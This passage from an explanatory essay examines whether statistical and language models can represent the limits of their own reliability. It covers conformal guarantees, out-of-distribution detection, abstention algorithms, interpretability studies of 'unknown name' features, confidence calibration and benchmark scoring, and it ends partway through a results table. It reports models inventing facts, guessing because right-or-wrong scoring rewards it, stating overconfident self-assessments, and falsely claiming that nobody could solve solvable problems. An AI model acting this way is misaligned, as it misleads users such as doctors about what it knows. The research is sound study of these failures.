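| All patients together | 95% | 1.00 | 19 |
| 10% of patients | 99.5% | 1.43 | 199 |
| 1% of patients | 99.95% | 1.78 | 1,999 |
| 0.1% of patients | 99.995% | 2.07 | 19,999 |

An interval 43% wider may be worth accepting to protect each tenth of the patients. But a few lengths of stay are extreme, so the real intervals would probably be wider than those in the table.

The theorem is much less restrictive if the hospital names the groups in advance. The hospital can then calibrate the intervals separately for men under 25, men aged 25 to 35 and so on. With 20 held-out patients under 40, the conformal rule ranks their errors from smallest to largest and uses the one at position 0.95 × 21 = 19.95, rounded up to 20, so the largest error sets the width. The interval may be very wide, but the 95% guarantee now applies to patients under 40 as a group. Barber and colleagues extend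 this to large collections of overlapping groups, if the hospital has enough data for the complexity of the collection. According to *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025), later methods have come closer to individual coverage by relaxing the guarantee or adding assumptions about the data.

The impossibility therefore applies only to protecting every patient, or every group, without any assumptions. The hospital can still protect the groups it thinks of, but it can't protect groups like the Hispanic patients over 40 in Yousefzadeh and Cao's example until somebody identifies them as a group.

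### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Since the hospital can't promise accuracy for every patient, it might settle for a detector that flags unfamiliar ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and Liu (2024) examine whether a program can learn to do this from familiar examples alone. Their standard is "probably approximately correct" learning, under which enough data should make a large error unlikely. They find a condition that any learnable problem must meet and prove that in several situations no algorithm can succeed, though they add that these may not arise in practice.

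Suppose two hospitals have identical training records of patients aged 40 to 80. The unfamiliar patients at the first hospital will be people in their twenties. At the second, they will be 60-year-olds with a rare heart condition and otherwise ordinary records. A detector that flags everyone under 40 works at the first hospital but misses every unfamiliar patient at the second. Developers can't use the training data to work out which detector each hospital needs, because the data are the same at both. If familiar and unfamiliar patients have the same records, no detector can separate them, however much data it has.

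Detection is possible if familiar and unfamiliar patients never share a record and the number of possible records is finite. The detector can then flag every record absent from the training data. It will catch all the unfamiliar patients, and its false alarms will become rare as the data grow. With k possible records and n training patients, the expected share of familiar patients it flags is at most about k/(2.7n). For 20 yes-or-no facts, k is 1,048,576, so in the worst case the hospital would need about 39 million patients to keep false alarms below 1%. Real patients cluster in far fewer combinations, so the hospital would probably need much less data.

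*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) reaches a more hopeful view by distinguishing two kinds of guarantee. A uniform guarantee gives a number of examples that is enough whatever the truth is, while a non-uniform guarantee lets that number depend on the truth. Several problems that are impossible by the uniform standard are possible by the non-uniform one, and the paper provides an algorithm for every learnable case. But the hospital doesn't know the truth in advance, so it may not be able to tell from a non-uniform guarantee when it has collected enough records.

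### Why training can reward false certainty

Some methods instead train a network to report its uncertainty by returning a range of possible risks rather than a single risk. For the 23-year-old, the range might be 1% to 30%, and its width would express the network's epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) shows how hard it is to get this width right with the usual kind of training, which adjusts a network to reduce its average penalty on past cases.

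The problem already appears with a simple penalty. Let y be 1 if a patient dies and 0 otherwise, and let the model return possible risks θ with mean m and variance v. If training penalises each possible risk by its squared distance from the outcome, the average penalty is

average of (θ − y)² = (m − y)² + v.

The penalty is always lowest when v, the spread, is zero. Suppose that 1 of 10 similar patients died, or that 100 of 1,000 did. In both cases, training leads the model to predict a 10% risk with no spread, although the estimate from 10 patients is far less reliable. If training penalises only the mean, the penalty doesn't depend on v, so the model can return any spread.

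Developers can add a term that rewards spread, but the weight they give it then determines how uncertain the model appears. *Pitfalls* finds that most methods for measuring epistemic uncertainty are similarly arbitrary, because they have settings that directly change the amount of uncertainty. For example, a model's measured uncertainty can grow just because developers let it fit the data more flexibly.

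Other approaches can still distinguish an estimate based on 10 patients from one based on 1,000. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every risk as equally likely gives a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points after 1 death in 10 patients, and about 1 point after 100 in 1,000. Both figures depend on that starting assumption and on the assumption that the new patient resembles the old ones. The result therefore counts against one way of producing reports of uncertainty, and a hospital could choose another.

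### The regress of frames

All of these results take the model's variables and categories for granted. Fauriat argues that the most serious errors come from outside them and so don't widen the model's error bars. His essay retells the story of a turkey that is fed every morning and grows more confident with each meal that it will be fed again. After 300 mornings, the rain forecaster's formula would give the turkey a 301/302 chance (99.7%) of being fed the next morning. Its confidence is highest on the day before the holiday, when the farmer kills it.

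If the hospital responded by writing a procedure to judge whether a model's variables are adequate, the procedure would need its own list of things to check, and that list might be incomplete. A procedure for checking the list would have the same problem, and so on. Fauriat concludes that no formal method can settle the choice of frame. He draws support from David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning algorithm does better than another when performance is averaged over every possible pattern in the data. An algorithm can do well only by favouring some patterns, and the justification for favouring them has to come from outside the algorithm. Ruetsche's objection to surveys of possible physical theories has the same structure.

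The regress does show that no series of checks can completely certify a frame. But what lies outside a model's specification sometimes shows up in the data, even though it is missing from the error bars, so Fauriat is only partly right that it "does not appear at all". The hospital's model had no term for whatever made young patients different, yet half of those with a 10% estimate died, and counting deaths by age would have revealed this. No analysis of the records, however, would reveal that a discharge to a hospice isn't a success, because that requires knowing what happens to patients there.

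The regress is also less damaging than it sounds, because a check doesn't need to be perfect to be useful. A second check that fails in different cases can catch errors the first misses. Fauriat himself accepts that some frames are demonstrably better than others, and he notes that new considerations can enter a system when another person points them out or when the system comes across them by exploring. Exploration does little harm when a system recommends films, but it may be unacceptable in an intensive-care unit, where a bad action could injure a patient.

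### Why Gödel's theorem doesn't settle the matter

People sometimes also cite Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem to argue that no AI system can establish its own reliability. The theorem applies to any formal system whose axioms a program could list and which includes enough arithmetic. If such a system is consistent, meaning it never proves both a statement and its negation, it can't prove its own consistency.

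But the hospital wants to know how often its model is wrong, and consistency has little to do with that. Kadane's believer in rain on odd-numbered days is consistent and would be wrong about half the time in many places. The hospital also doesn't need a proof. The 300 correct predictions in the earlier example support an error rate of at most 1.75%, and counting them takes only simple arithmetic, which Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent. The remaining uncertainty comes from the limited number of patients and the chance that new patients will differ from them.

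The theorem also allows one system to prove another consistent. Standard set theory, for instance, proves that ordinary arithmetic is consistent. Even if a system could prove its own consistency, the proof would be poor evidence, since an inconsistent system can prove anything, including that it is consistent. The theorem is at most a reminder that a system's assessment of itself needs support from elsewhere.

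### Abstaining with the help of new cases

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves guarantees for inputs that may differ from the training data in any way, even if an adversary picks them. It avoids the impossibility results by letting the system abstain and by giving it the new cases, without the correct answers, as extra information.

Suppose a drug works only when its level in the blood lies between two unknown limits. In the training data, it worked for patients with levels from 4 to 7 and failed for those below 2 or above 9. The lower limit must lie between 2 and 4 and the upper limit between 7 and 9, so a system that declines to answer in these two gaps makes no mistakes. If the drug instead failed for every patient in the training data, the working range could lie in any gap between neighboring levels, and declining in every gap would mean declining for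 nearly everyone. But if the system has the new patients' levels before it answers, it can decline only in gaps that contain more than five new patients and predict failure everywhere else. The working range fits inside a single gap, so at most five predictions will be wrong.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to other kinds of rule:

1. Train a rule h on the labelled cases.
2. Look for another rule of the same kind that agrees with h on every training case but disagrees with it on many new cases.
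3. Decline to answer wherever the two rules disagree.
4. Repeat this for the remaining cases until no rule disagrees with h on more than a small share of them.

The true rule is one of the candidates in the search. If h were wrong about many of the remaining cases, the true rule would give different answers there, and Rejectron wouldn't have stopped. Rejectron also never declines a training case, so it will rarely decline a new case from the same population.

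The guarantee depends on the number n of labelled cases, an equal number of new ones, and the complexity d of the kind of rule (its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that such rules can divide up in every possible way). With probability at least 1 − δ, the system declines at most a share ε of cases like the training ones and gives wrong answers to at most 2ε of the new ones, where

ε = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n.

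For the drug, d is 2. If δ is 5% and there are a million cases of each kind, at most 1.5% of familiar patients get no answer and at most 3.1% of new patients get a wrong one. With 10,000 cases of each kind, these limits rise to 13% and 26%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that part of this need for data is unavoidable, because in the worst case errors and abstentions together can't shrink faster than roughly √(d/n).

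In a handwriting test, an unsupervised version of the system saw only lower-case letters, then received a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. It declined to answer for most of the capitals and was highly accurate on the letters it answered. A similar situation would arise if a trauma unit began admitting young patients. Many rules that fit the older patients' records would disagree with one another about the younger ones, so the system would decline to answer for them even if no one had mentioned age.

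The guarantee holds, however, only if the correct answer for a given record stays the same, so a new treatment would break it. The true rule must also belong to a known class, and deaths don't follow any exact rule. If even the best rule in the class is wrong 4% of the time, the lowest combined rate of errors and abstentions that anyone can guarantee is on the order of √0.04, or 20%. If the new cases look nothing like the old ones, there is also no useful limit on how many the system declines. The error rate counts all new cases, including the declined ones, so the rate among the answers given may be much higher. Goldwasser and colleagues warn against using the method when uneven refusals would themselves be harmful, for example when a system trained mostly on light-skinned faces would decline to answer for people with darker skin.

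### Checking a model from outside its assumptions

Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, accept that a Bayesian calculation can't find its own faults. It assumes that one of its hypotheses is exactly true. If none is, more data will favour whichever fits best, which may still be badly wrong about the quantity that matters. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis is difficult, because nobody knows how probable the data would be if it were true, and including it could change all the other probabilities substantially.

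Their solution is for the statistician to check the model from outside the calculation. After fitting the model, the statistician uses it to simulate many new datasets and sees whether they resemble the real one. With the rain forecaster's model, fitted to 1,000 days of alternating weather, each simulation would switch between wet and dry about 500 times, give or take 16. The real data switch 999 times. The statistician can see from this that the model is clearly wrong, even without having a better one.

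Whether the model passes depends on what the statistician compares. If the statistician had compared the number of wet days, the real figure of 500 would have been in the middle of the simulated figures, and the model would have passed. Gelman and Shalizi therefore borrow the idea of a severe test from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Passing a test is good evidence for a model only if the model would probably have failed had it contained the error being tested for.

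Researchers studying American voters first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted model showed that it didn't, and a revised model revealed a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. When the researchers tried to include ethnic groups after the 2008 election, the revised model failed too, and they had to extend it again.

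The hospital's software could run these checks every night and alert a doctor when one fails, even though the checks are outside the model's assumptions. On the broader reading of "the model itself", which includes the assessor and other added programs, the system would then represent and report a limit that the original calculation couldn't. People still have to choose the comparisons, and there is no complete theory of how to choose them. Statisticians disagree about whether simulation checks detect enough errors. *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (2019) reports that Gelman considers his own philosophy of checking underdeveloped.

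### Limits to represent and limits to acknowledge

No model can satisfy the strong form of the thesis if it requires representing every limit of the model's validity. A much more reasonable requirement is to represent known kinds of failure, which somebody can describe in advance and which leave some trace in data the system can use. Examples include an age outside the training range and a group of patients for whom past estimates were too low. The description can be quite general. Rejectron, for example, does not need anyone to identify the unfamiliar patients, as long as the class of possible rules is right.

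A system cannot detect some failures when it produces its output. The record has no field for the 23-year-old's heart condition, and a new treatment can change the death rate weeks before the hospital has enough outcomes to notice. For such failures, the system can give only a general warning that is the same for every patient.

A general statement can still contain some information. Suppose a group of hospitals has used 40 models for at least a year, and 6 of them had a serious fault that nobody had listed. A hospital could then put the chance of such a fault in its new model at very roughly 15%. This figure wouldn't help a doctor decide which patients to worry about, but it would be a good reason to keep recording outcomes and to let the doctor overrule the model's estimate.

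## Whether language models represent what they do not know

The hospital can add an age check to its model because the model's developers know that age matters. A language model is a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. People can ask it about almost any subject, so nobody could write a check for every kind of question it might get wrong. Detecting those questions would be much easier if training had already produced an internal state that tracks what the model does not know.

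Evidence that a language model represents what it does not know has to rule out the simpler explanation that the model represents only how hard a question is. Someone who has never used a particular model could still predict that it will do better on the capital of France than on the middle name of a Victorian mayor. The prediction would probably be right, but it would be based only on the difficulty of the questions. Researchers have two main ways to distinguish these explanations. They can compare models that know different things and check whether each model's internal signal matches the gaps in that model's knowledge, or they can alter the signal inside a model and see whether its answers change.

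### Asking a model about its own answers

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, then a second prompt asked whether that answer was true. P(True) is the probability the model gave to "true". With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. With 20 examples, it was reasonably well calibrated, and answers that scored above 50% were right much more often than the model's answers overall.

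They also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability of "I know", before giving any answer. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions, and if 20 of the 30 were right, the model learned to give that question a score of about 67%. The table shows how well the scores of the largest model worked on other tasks. The AUC here compares questions the model usually gets right with those it usually gets wrong:

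| Task | AUC after training on trivia only | AUC after training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing story passages | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing short programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Some of the signal carries over to new tasks, but the scores often don't match how often the model is right. After training on trivia alone, the model generally gave low scores to the story passages, including those it could complete.

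Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) measures more than question difficulty by comparing two models of the same size, A and B, that had learned from different text. On the 650 trivia questions that only A got right, the average P(IK) was 46% for A and 41% for B. On the 826 that only B got right, it was 41% for A and 48% for B. Each model's average was higher on the questions that only it got right, but only by five to seven percentage points. They also trained both models to predict A's successes, and B did as well as A (an AUC of 0.86 for each). At predicting B's successes, B did slightly better than A, with 0.87 against 0.85. An outsider with a record of a model's past answers can therefore predict its successes almost as well as the model itself can, at least with these models.

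Most of these results come from models that had only learned to predict text. Companies usually then train a model towards answers that people prefer, which can damage its calibration. According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023), the model was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions before this stage and much less so after it. Kadavath and colleagues saw a similar loss but largely repaired it on three tasks by making every probability less extreme in the same way. Their adjustment turns 90% into about 71% when there are two options. This change adds no information about any particular question, so the preference training must have preserved much of the model's information about which answers were likely to be correct.

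### Asking the same question ten times

Another approach looks at how much a model's answers vary. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described a measure called semantic entropy in *Nature* in 2024. Suppose a doctor asks a language model for the maximum daily dose of a drug. The simplest version of the method then works as follows:

1. Sample ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model can judge. "4 g" and "4,000 mg a day" belong together.
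3. Work out the share p of the answers in each group.
4. Calculate the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, and abstain if it is above a chosen threshold.

If six of ten answers give 4 grams, three give 3 grams and one gives 2 grams, the entropy is 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten agreed and 2.30 if all ten differed. Without grouping the answers by meaning, ten different wordings of the same dose would also score 2.30.

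The method misses errors that a model repeats. Suppose regulators lowered the maximum dose last year, but most of the text the model learned from gives the old figure. All ten answers may then state the same wrong dose, which would make the entropy 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed the measure for arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next, and didn't claim it would catch repeated ones.

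A system that runs this calculation for each question represents a limit, because it computes something about the case at hand. But anyone who can send the model the same question ten times can run the calculation too, so the result doesn't show whether the model has an internal state that tracks what it doesn't know.

### Familiar names in Gemma and Claude

Researchers look for such a state by examining the model's computations between the question and the answer. A language model passes text through a series of layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every word. Some patterns in these numbers, called features, become active only for a recognisable kind of input.

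Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. They counted a basketball player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active mainly for known names and another mainly for unknown ones, across all four categories. The unknown-name feature responded to the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and to "20 Angry Men", a film that doesn't exist.

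When they then strengthened the unknown-name feature in the smaller of their two Gemma models, the model declined to answer nearly every question, including one about a famous player. When they strengthened the known-name feature, it invented facts about a made-up player called Wilson Brown. Removing the unknown-name feature made the model refuse much less often. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Meta's Llama 3.1. The alterations were also large, about twice the size of the model's whole internal state at the point where they were applied.

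Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the version of Gemma that only predicts text, yet the same features also controlled refusals in the version trained for conversation. This suggests that the model had learned a signal about its own knowledge before anyone rewarded it for admitting ignorance, and that the later training used that signal.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) describes how such a signal could work in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Lindsey and colleagues found a group of "can't answer" features that seem to be active by default whenever a user asks a question. If the user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays, features for known names and known answers switch these off, and the model answers "Basketball". The "can't answer" features stay active when the question is about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar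 name, and the model declines to answer. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the known-answer features in the question about Batkin, the model named a sport apparently at random.

The same mechanism can explain some errors. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar, and when Lindsey and colleagues suppressed them strongly enough, the model declined to answer. Familiarity is only a rough guide to knowledge of a particular fact, as leverage was to whether a toxicity model suited a compound. This signal is therefore likely to miss cases where the name is famous but the fact is obscure.

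Lindsey and colleagues caution that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they chose to present cases in which it worked. Some of their interventions also failed. For example, activating the unknown-name features in the question about Michael Jordan didn't make the model decline to answer, so they believe they have found only part of the mechanism.

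### The Commit-Abstain Circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the decision to answer or abstain in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Before a model writes anything, it gives a score to every word or part of a word that could come first. Nguyen and colleagues took the highest score among openings that lead to an abstention, such as "Insufficient evidence", and subtracted it from the highest score among all other openings:

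Δ = z_commit − z_abstain.

If Δ is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The sign of Δ matched what the models then did in 97.6% of cases.

Half of the task was to recognise unanswerable questions. Some had no definite answer, some came with a passage that didn't contain the answer, and others lacked a document needed to work it out. Δ was usually higher for answerable questions, with an average AUC of 0.81. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that the models' internal states contain information about whether a question is answerable. Their interventions are more informative than this conclusion, which is correct but doesn't prove much, because the text of the question and its passage contains at least as much of that information as anything the model computes from it.

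To find which components affect whether a model answers or abstains, the researchers attached an adjustable gate to each one and trained the gates to separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. They then pushed all the gates towards closed in one run and towards open in another. They classed components whose gates stayed open despite the push to close as promoting commitment to an answer, and components whose gates stayed closed despite the push to open as promoting abstention. In the median model, the two groups made up 5.2% of all components. The commitment components tended to act in earlier layers. The abstention components acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision to answer.

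Making a group's output up to three times stronger changed the models' decisions:

| Intervention | Unanswerable questions the models leaned towards answering | Answerable questions they leaned towards declining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6% | 32.0% |
| Stronger commitment components | 41.8% | 21.0% |
| Stronger abstention components | 19.7% | 41.5% |

These components clearly influence whether a model answers. But the two error rates add up to between 61% and 63% in every row, so strengthening either group only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other, much as changing the threshold in Chow's rule does.

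When Nguyen and colleagues removed the abstention components, the AUC fell by only 0.03 on average. Removing the commitment components reduced it by 0.17, compared with 0.07 for random components. The two kinds of question therefore seem to differ mostly in how strongly the model moves towards an answer, and less in any specific signal for questions it can't answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku may be similar. Its "can't answer" features are on by default, so the information about a particular name comes from the features that turn them off.

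The models also make poor use of this information. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small separate network to read the outputs of the circuit's components and decide whether to answer. It made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the sign of Δ, and it cut wrongly declined questions from 32.0% to 12.7%. A similar network that read randomly chosen components was right only about 69% of the time. The approach also worked on two new sets of questions without further training. It beat the sign of Δ in all 12 models, including two with 27 and 35 billion parameters, by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

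However, the study covers only unanswerable questions, not questions the model gets wrong. If a doctor asks for a patient's blood type and the notes don't mention it, no reader of the notes could answer. If the doctor asks for the maximum dose of a rare drug, the answer exists, but the model may not have learned it. The experiments show that models can partly recognise the first situation, which any careful reader could also do. They don't test whether models can recognise the second, which is what representing their own ignorance would mean.

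### Reported confidence

Users usually see a model's words and not its internal states, so it also matters whether models report higher confidence when they are right. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (Woo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models. Each model wrote two solutions to each problem, chose the better one and reported its confidence from 0 to 100. Three other language models voted on which solution was better. Over 17,420 choices, average confidence was only half a percentage point higher when the model agreed with the vote than when it disagreed. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and dataset, average confidence was higher when the model disagreed.

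A low average calibration error can hide overconfidence. JiuZhang3.0-7B, a model trained for mathematics, had the lowest calibration error of the six models in the paper's main comparison. In 54% of its choices it reported a confidence of about 50% and was right 49% of the time, so it was well calibrated but no more accurate than a coin toss. In another 44% it reported about 98.5% and was right only 58% of the time. The average error across these choices was about 18 percentage points, but it was about 40 points when the model reported near certainty.

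Woo and colleagues therefore look at each category of problem separately. A category such as algebra counts in a model's favour only if the model's accuracy is at least γ and its average confidence is within τ of that accuracy. With γ at 80% and τ at 10 points, a category with 85% accuracy and 90% average confidence would count. The measure adds up the results over many values of γ and τ, using only pairs in which γ exceeds τ by more than 50 points, so that categories with low accuracy can't count. JiuZhang scored 0.019 on this measure, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.209 despite a higher overall calibration error. Someone who chose between them by average calibration alone would pick JiuZhang, even though its high confidence is a less reliable sign of accuracy.

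The half-point gap may make the models look worse than they are. If both of a model's solutions are correct, or both are wrong, they may be about equally good, so disagreeing with the judges' vote isn't really a mistake. The three judges were unanimous in only 53% to 75% of cases. But when Woo and colleagues kept only the unanimous cases, the gap was still only 0.8 points, and 38% of the choices made with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

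### Abstention that depends on the prompt

When a model abstains, the prompt may be part of the reason. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three commercial models logic problems in which a conclusion was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average. GPT-5.4-nano's accuracy fell from 62% to 23% on one set of problems. The extra option made little difference on ordinary questions with four possible answers.

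The models reacted in almost the same way when the third option was an unrelated word, such as "Cerulean", so the meaning of "Unknown" can't have caused the reaction. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models imitate abstention without being uncertain. But the models may have been uncertain already and used whatever option was available to express it. In line with this, one model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty, and the models abstained more often on problems that needed more steps.

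When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and asked the same problems again, the models got about 66% of them right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If a model knew some of the answers and guessed the rest, it knew about a third of them (32% plus half of the remaining 68% gives 66%). Under Chow's rule, a model with a 66% chance of being right should abstain whenever abstaining is penalized less than 34% as much as a wrong answer. Many of these abstentions could therefore have been reasonable, although in about 41% of them the model's written reasoning had reached the right conclusion.

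The models' explanations for abstaining are harder to defend. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had abstained because they couldn't solve the problem or because nobody could. In at least 94.6% of cases, the models answered that nobody could, although all of these problems had answers. A doctor who received such an explanation might stop looking for an answer that a colleague could have given.

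The habit seems to come mainly from training models to follow instructions. Kadavath and colleagues' models, most of which had no such training, had the opposite bias and chose "none of the above" too rarely. In Google's Gemma 4 family, instruction training greatly increased abstention in the small models but had much less effect on those with 26 and 31 billion parameters. The problem may therefore be smaller in the most capable models.

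### Which of these signals are represented limits

The features for unknown names represent a limit, since they vary from name to name and altering them changes whether the model answers. The Commit-Abstain Circuit also represents a limit, for questions that have no answer or leave out information needed to answer them. Both are more flexible than an age check, because nobody had to list the unfamiliar names or the missing facts in advance.

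Neither tracks whether a particular answer is right. P(IK) comes closer, but it requires training on thousands of graded answers and loses much of its calibration on new tasks. It also seems to measure mostly how hard a question is. A doctor may not mind that, because a warning that a question is hard is useful whether it comes from the model's knowledge of itself or from someone else's record of the model's mistakes. On the broad reading of "the model itself", a separate assessor that gives this warning would do just as well.

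A model can also have such a signal without reporting it. Three of these studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. It has features for known and unknown names, and its Δ separates answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUC of 0.78. Yet when it chose between its own solutions in Woo and colleagues' test, its average confidence differed from its accuracy by 38.5 percentage points. A hospital therefore can't infer from the features that the model's stated confidence is reliable. Because the tasks differ, though, these results don't prove that the model had the relevant information and failed to report it.

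The experiments on the internals of models cover Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 2024, and open models with at most 35 billion parameters. Larger models may have better signals of their own ignorance. The trend in Kadavath and colleagues' results suggests this, but it comes from 2022 models and is weak evidence about the largest models of 2026.

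## Why language models answer when they should abstain

A language model may have internal features that mark a person's name as unfamiliar and still give a false date of birth for that person. This may be partly because of how developers test models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student who wants the highest mark should answer every question, even by guessing. If developers use such exams to train and choose models, they will tend to get models that guess.

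### Any guess beats "I don't know"

Suppose a test asks for the birthday of someone the model has no information about. A random date has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so under right-or-wrong scoring it earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Over 365 such questions, a model that always guesses gains about one point and states about 364 false birthdays. In general, if the model's best answer is right with probability p, answering earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering scores higher on average whenever p is above zero.

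This argument does not depend on how the model works. It also applies to models that can search the web, because a guess still scores better than admitting ignorance when the search finds nothing.

The proof is only a line or two long, so the case depends mostly on whether important tests use this scoring and whether the scores influence the models developers build. In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks from four popular leaderboards. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" might get 3 or 4, while a fair reply with factual errors would get 5 or 6. Some less prominent tests reward abstention, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a few of these can't outweigh the widely quoted ones.

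In a later version of the paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, compare two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
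| o4-mini | Guess if unsure | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction to guess, a leaderboard based on accuracy would put o4-mini first, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers as GPT-5-mini. The instruction reverses the order and also gives a rough idea of how sensible GPT-5-mini's abstentions were. The model answered an extra 62% of the questions, but its share of right answers rose by only 5.8 percentage points, so about 9% of the extra answers were right (assuming that its other answers stayed the same). A doctor would probably lose little if the model abstained on those questions.

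The comparison also shows a weakness in the argument from incentives. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini after o4-mini even though the newer model scored lower on this test, so a developer can accept a lower score in exchange for fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues show that current scoring favours guessing, but they don't test whether changing the scoring would lead companies to release different models.

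### Errors from the first stage of training

Models also learn to produce false facts before anyone gives them an exam. Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text, leads to errors even if the text contains none. Their clearest result concerns arbitrary facts such as birthdays, which follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one from another. With at least 99% probability,

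error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and m is the number of possible wrong answers, which is 364 for a birthday. The term δ measures how far the model's output differs from the frequencies in the training text.

The share s matters because, by an idea from Alan Turing, it estimates how often further facts from the same source will be new. If one in five facts in a sample appears only once, roughly one in five further facts will be new. A model that imitates the source will state facts of this kind at about the same rate, and it can only guess at them. With s at 20%, a billion examples and δ at zero, the formula gives an error rate of at least 18.9%. With a million examples, this lower bound falls to about 8%, so the simple version of the result, that the error rate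 is at least s, needs a lot of data.

The theorem doesn't make false answers inevitable. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but its output would look nothing like the training text, so δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues call such a model poorly calibrated, meaning that its output doesn't match the frequencies of text. A model could still abstain on every unknown birthday and state accurate confidence in its other answers. Later stages of training can push a model toward this behavior, and the scoring of answers matters at those stages.

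### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose a different exam. The instructions name a threshold t, a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p > t. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer costs 0.9/0.1 = 9 points, and the expected score is p − 9(1 − p) = 10p − 9:

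| Probability of being right | Right-or-wrong scoring | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | −4.00 |
| 1 in 365 | 0.003 | −0.99 | −8.97 |

This is Chow's rule on another scale. Chow's losses are 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one and c for abstention. Dividing each loss by c and subtracting the result from 1 gives scores of 1, 1 − 1/c and 0, respectively. With c = 0.1, a wrong answer scores −9, as in the last column, and the threshold, 1 − c, is 0.9.

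Some school exams have used such penalties for decades. The newer part of the proposal is to state the penalty in the prompt, and to do so in the main benchmarks, so that developers can't ignore it as they might ignore a separate test for false answers. If the penalty isn't in the prompt, a model that abstains often will score well when the penalty is large, and one that rarely abstains will score well when it is small. If the penalty is in the prompt, a single model can in principle do best at every penalty level by adjusting how often it abstains.

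The rule still leaves out much of what a careful person would do. It doesn't allow for answers like "some time in autumn", which is less useful than an exact birthday but much more likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a threshold. A doctor who asks about a drug dose doesn't add that a wrong answer would do nine times as much harm as a right one would do good, so even a model that followed stated thresholds perfectly would have to judge the stakes itself.

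### Whether models follow a threshold they are given

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran four leading models of the time on SimpleQA. They also tried a simple safeguard, in which the model answers twice and then checks whether its two answers agree. If they don't, the system returns "I don't know". The percentages below follow from the published scores, without any penalty in the prompt:

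| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right with safeguard | Wrong with safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
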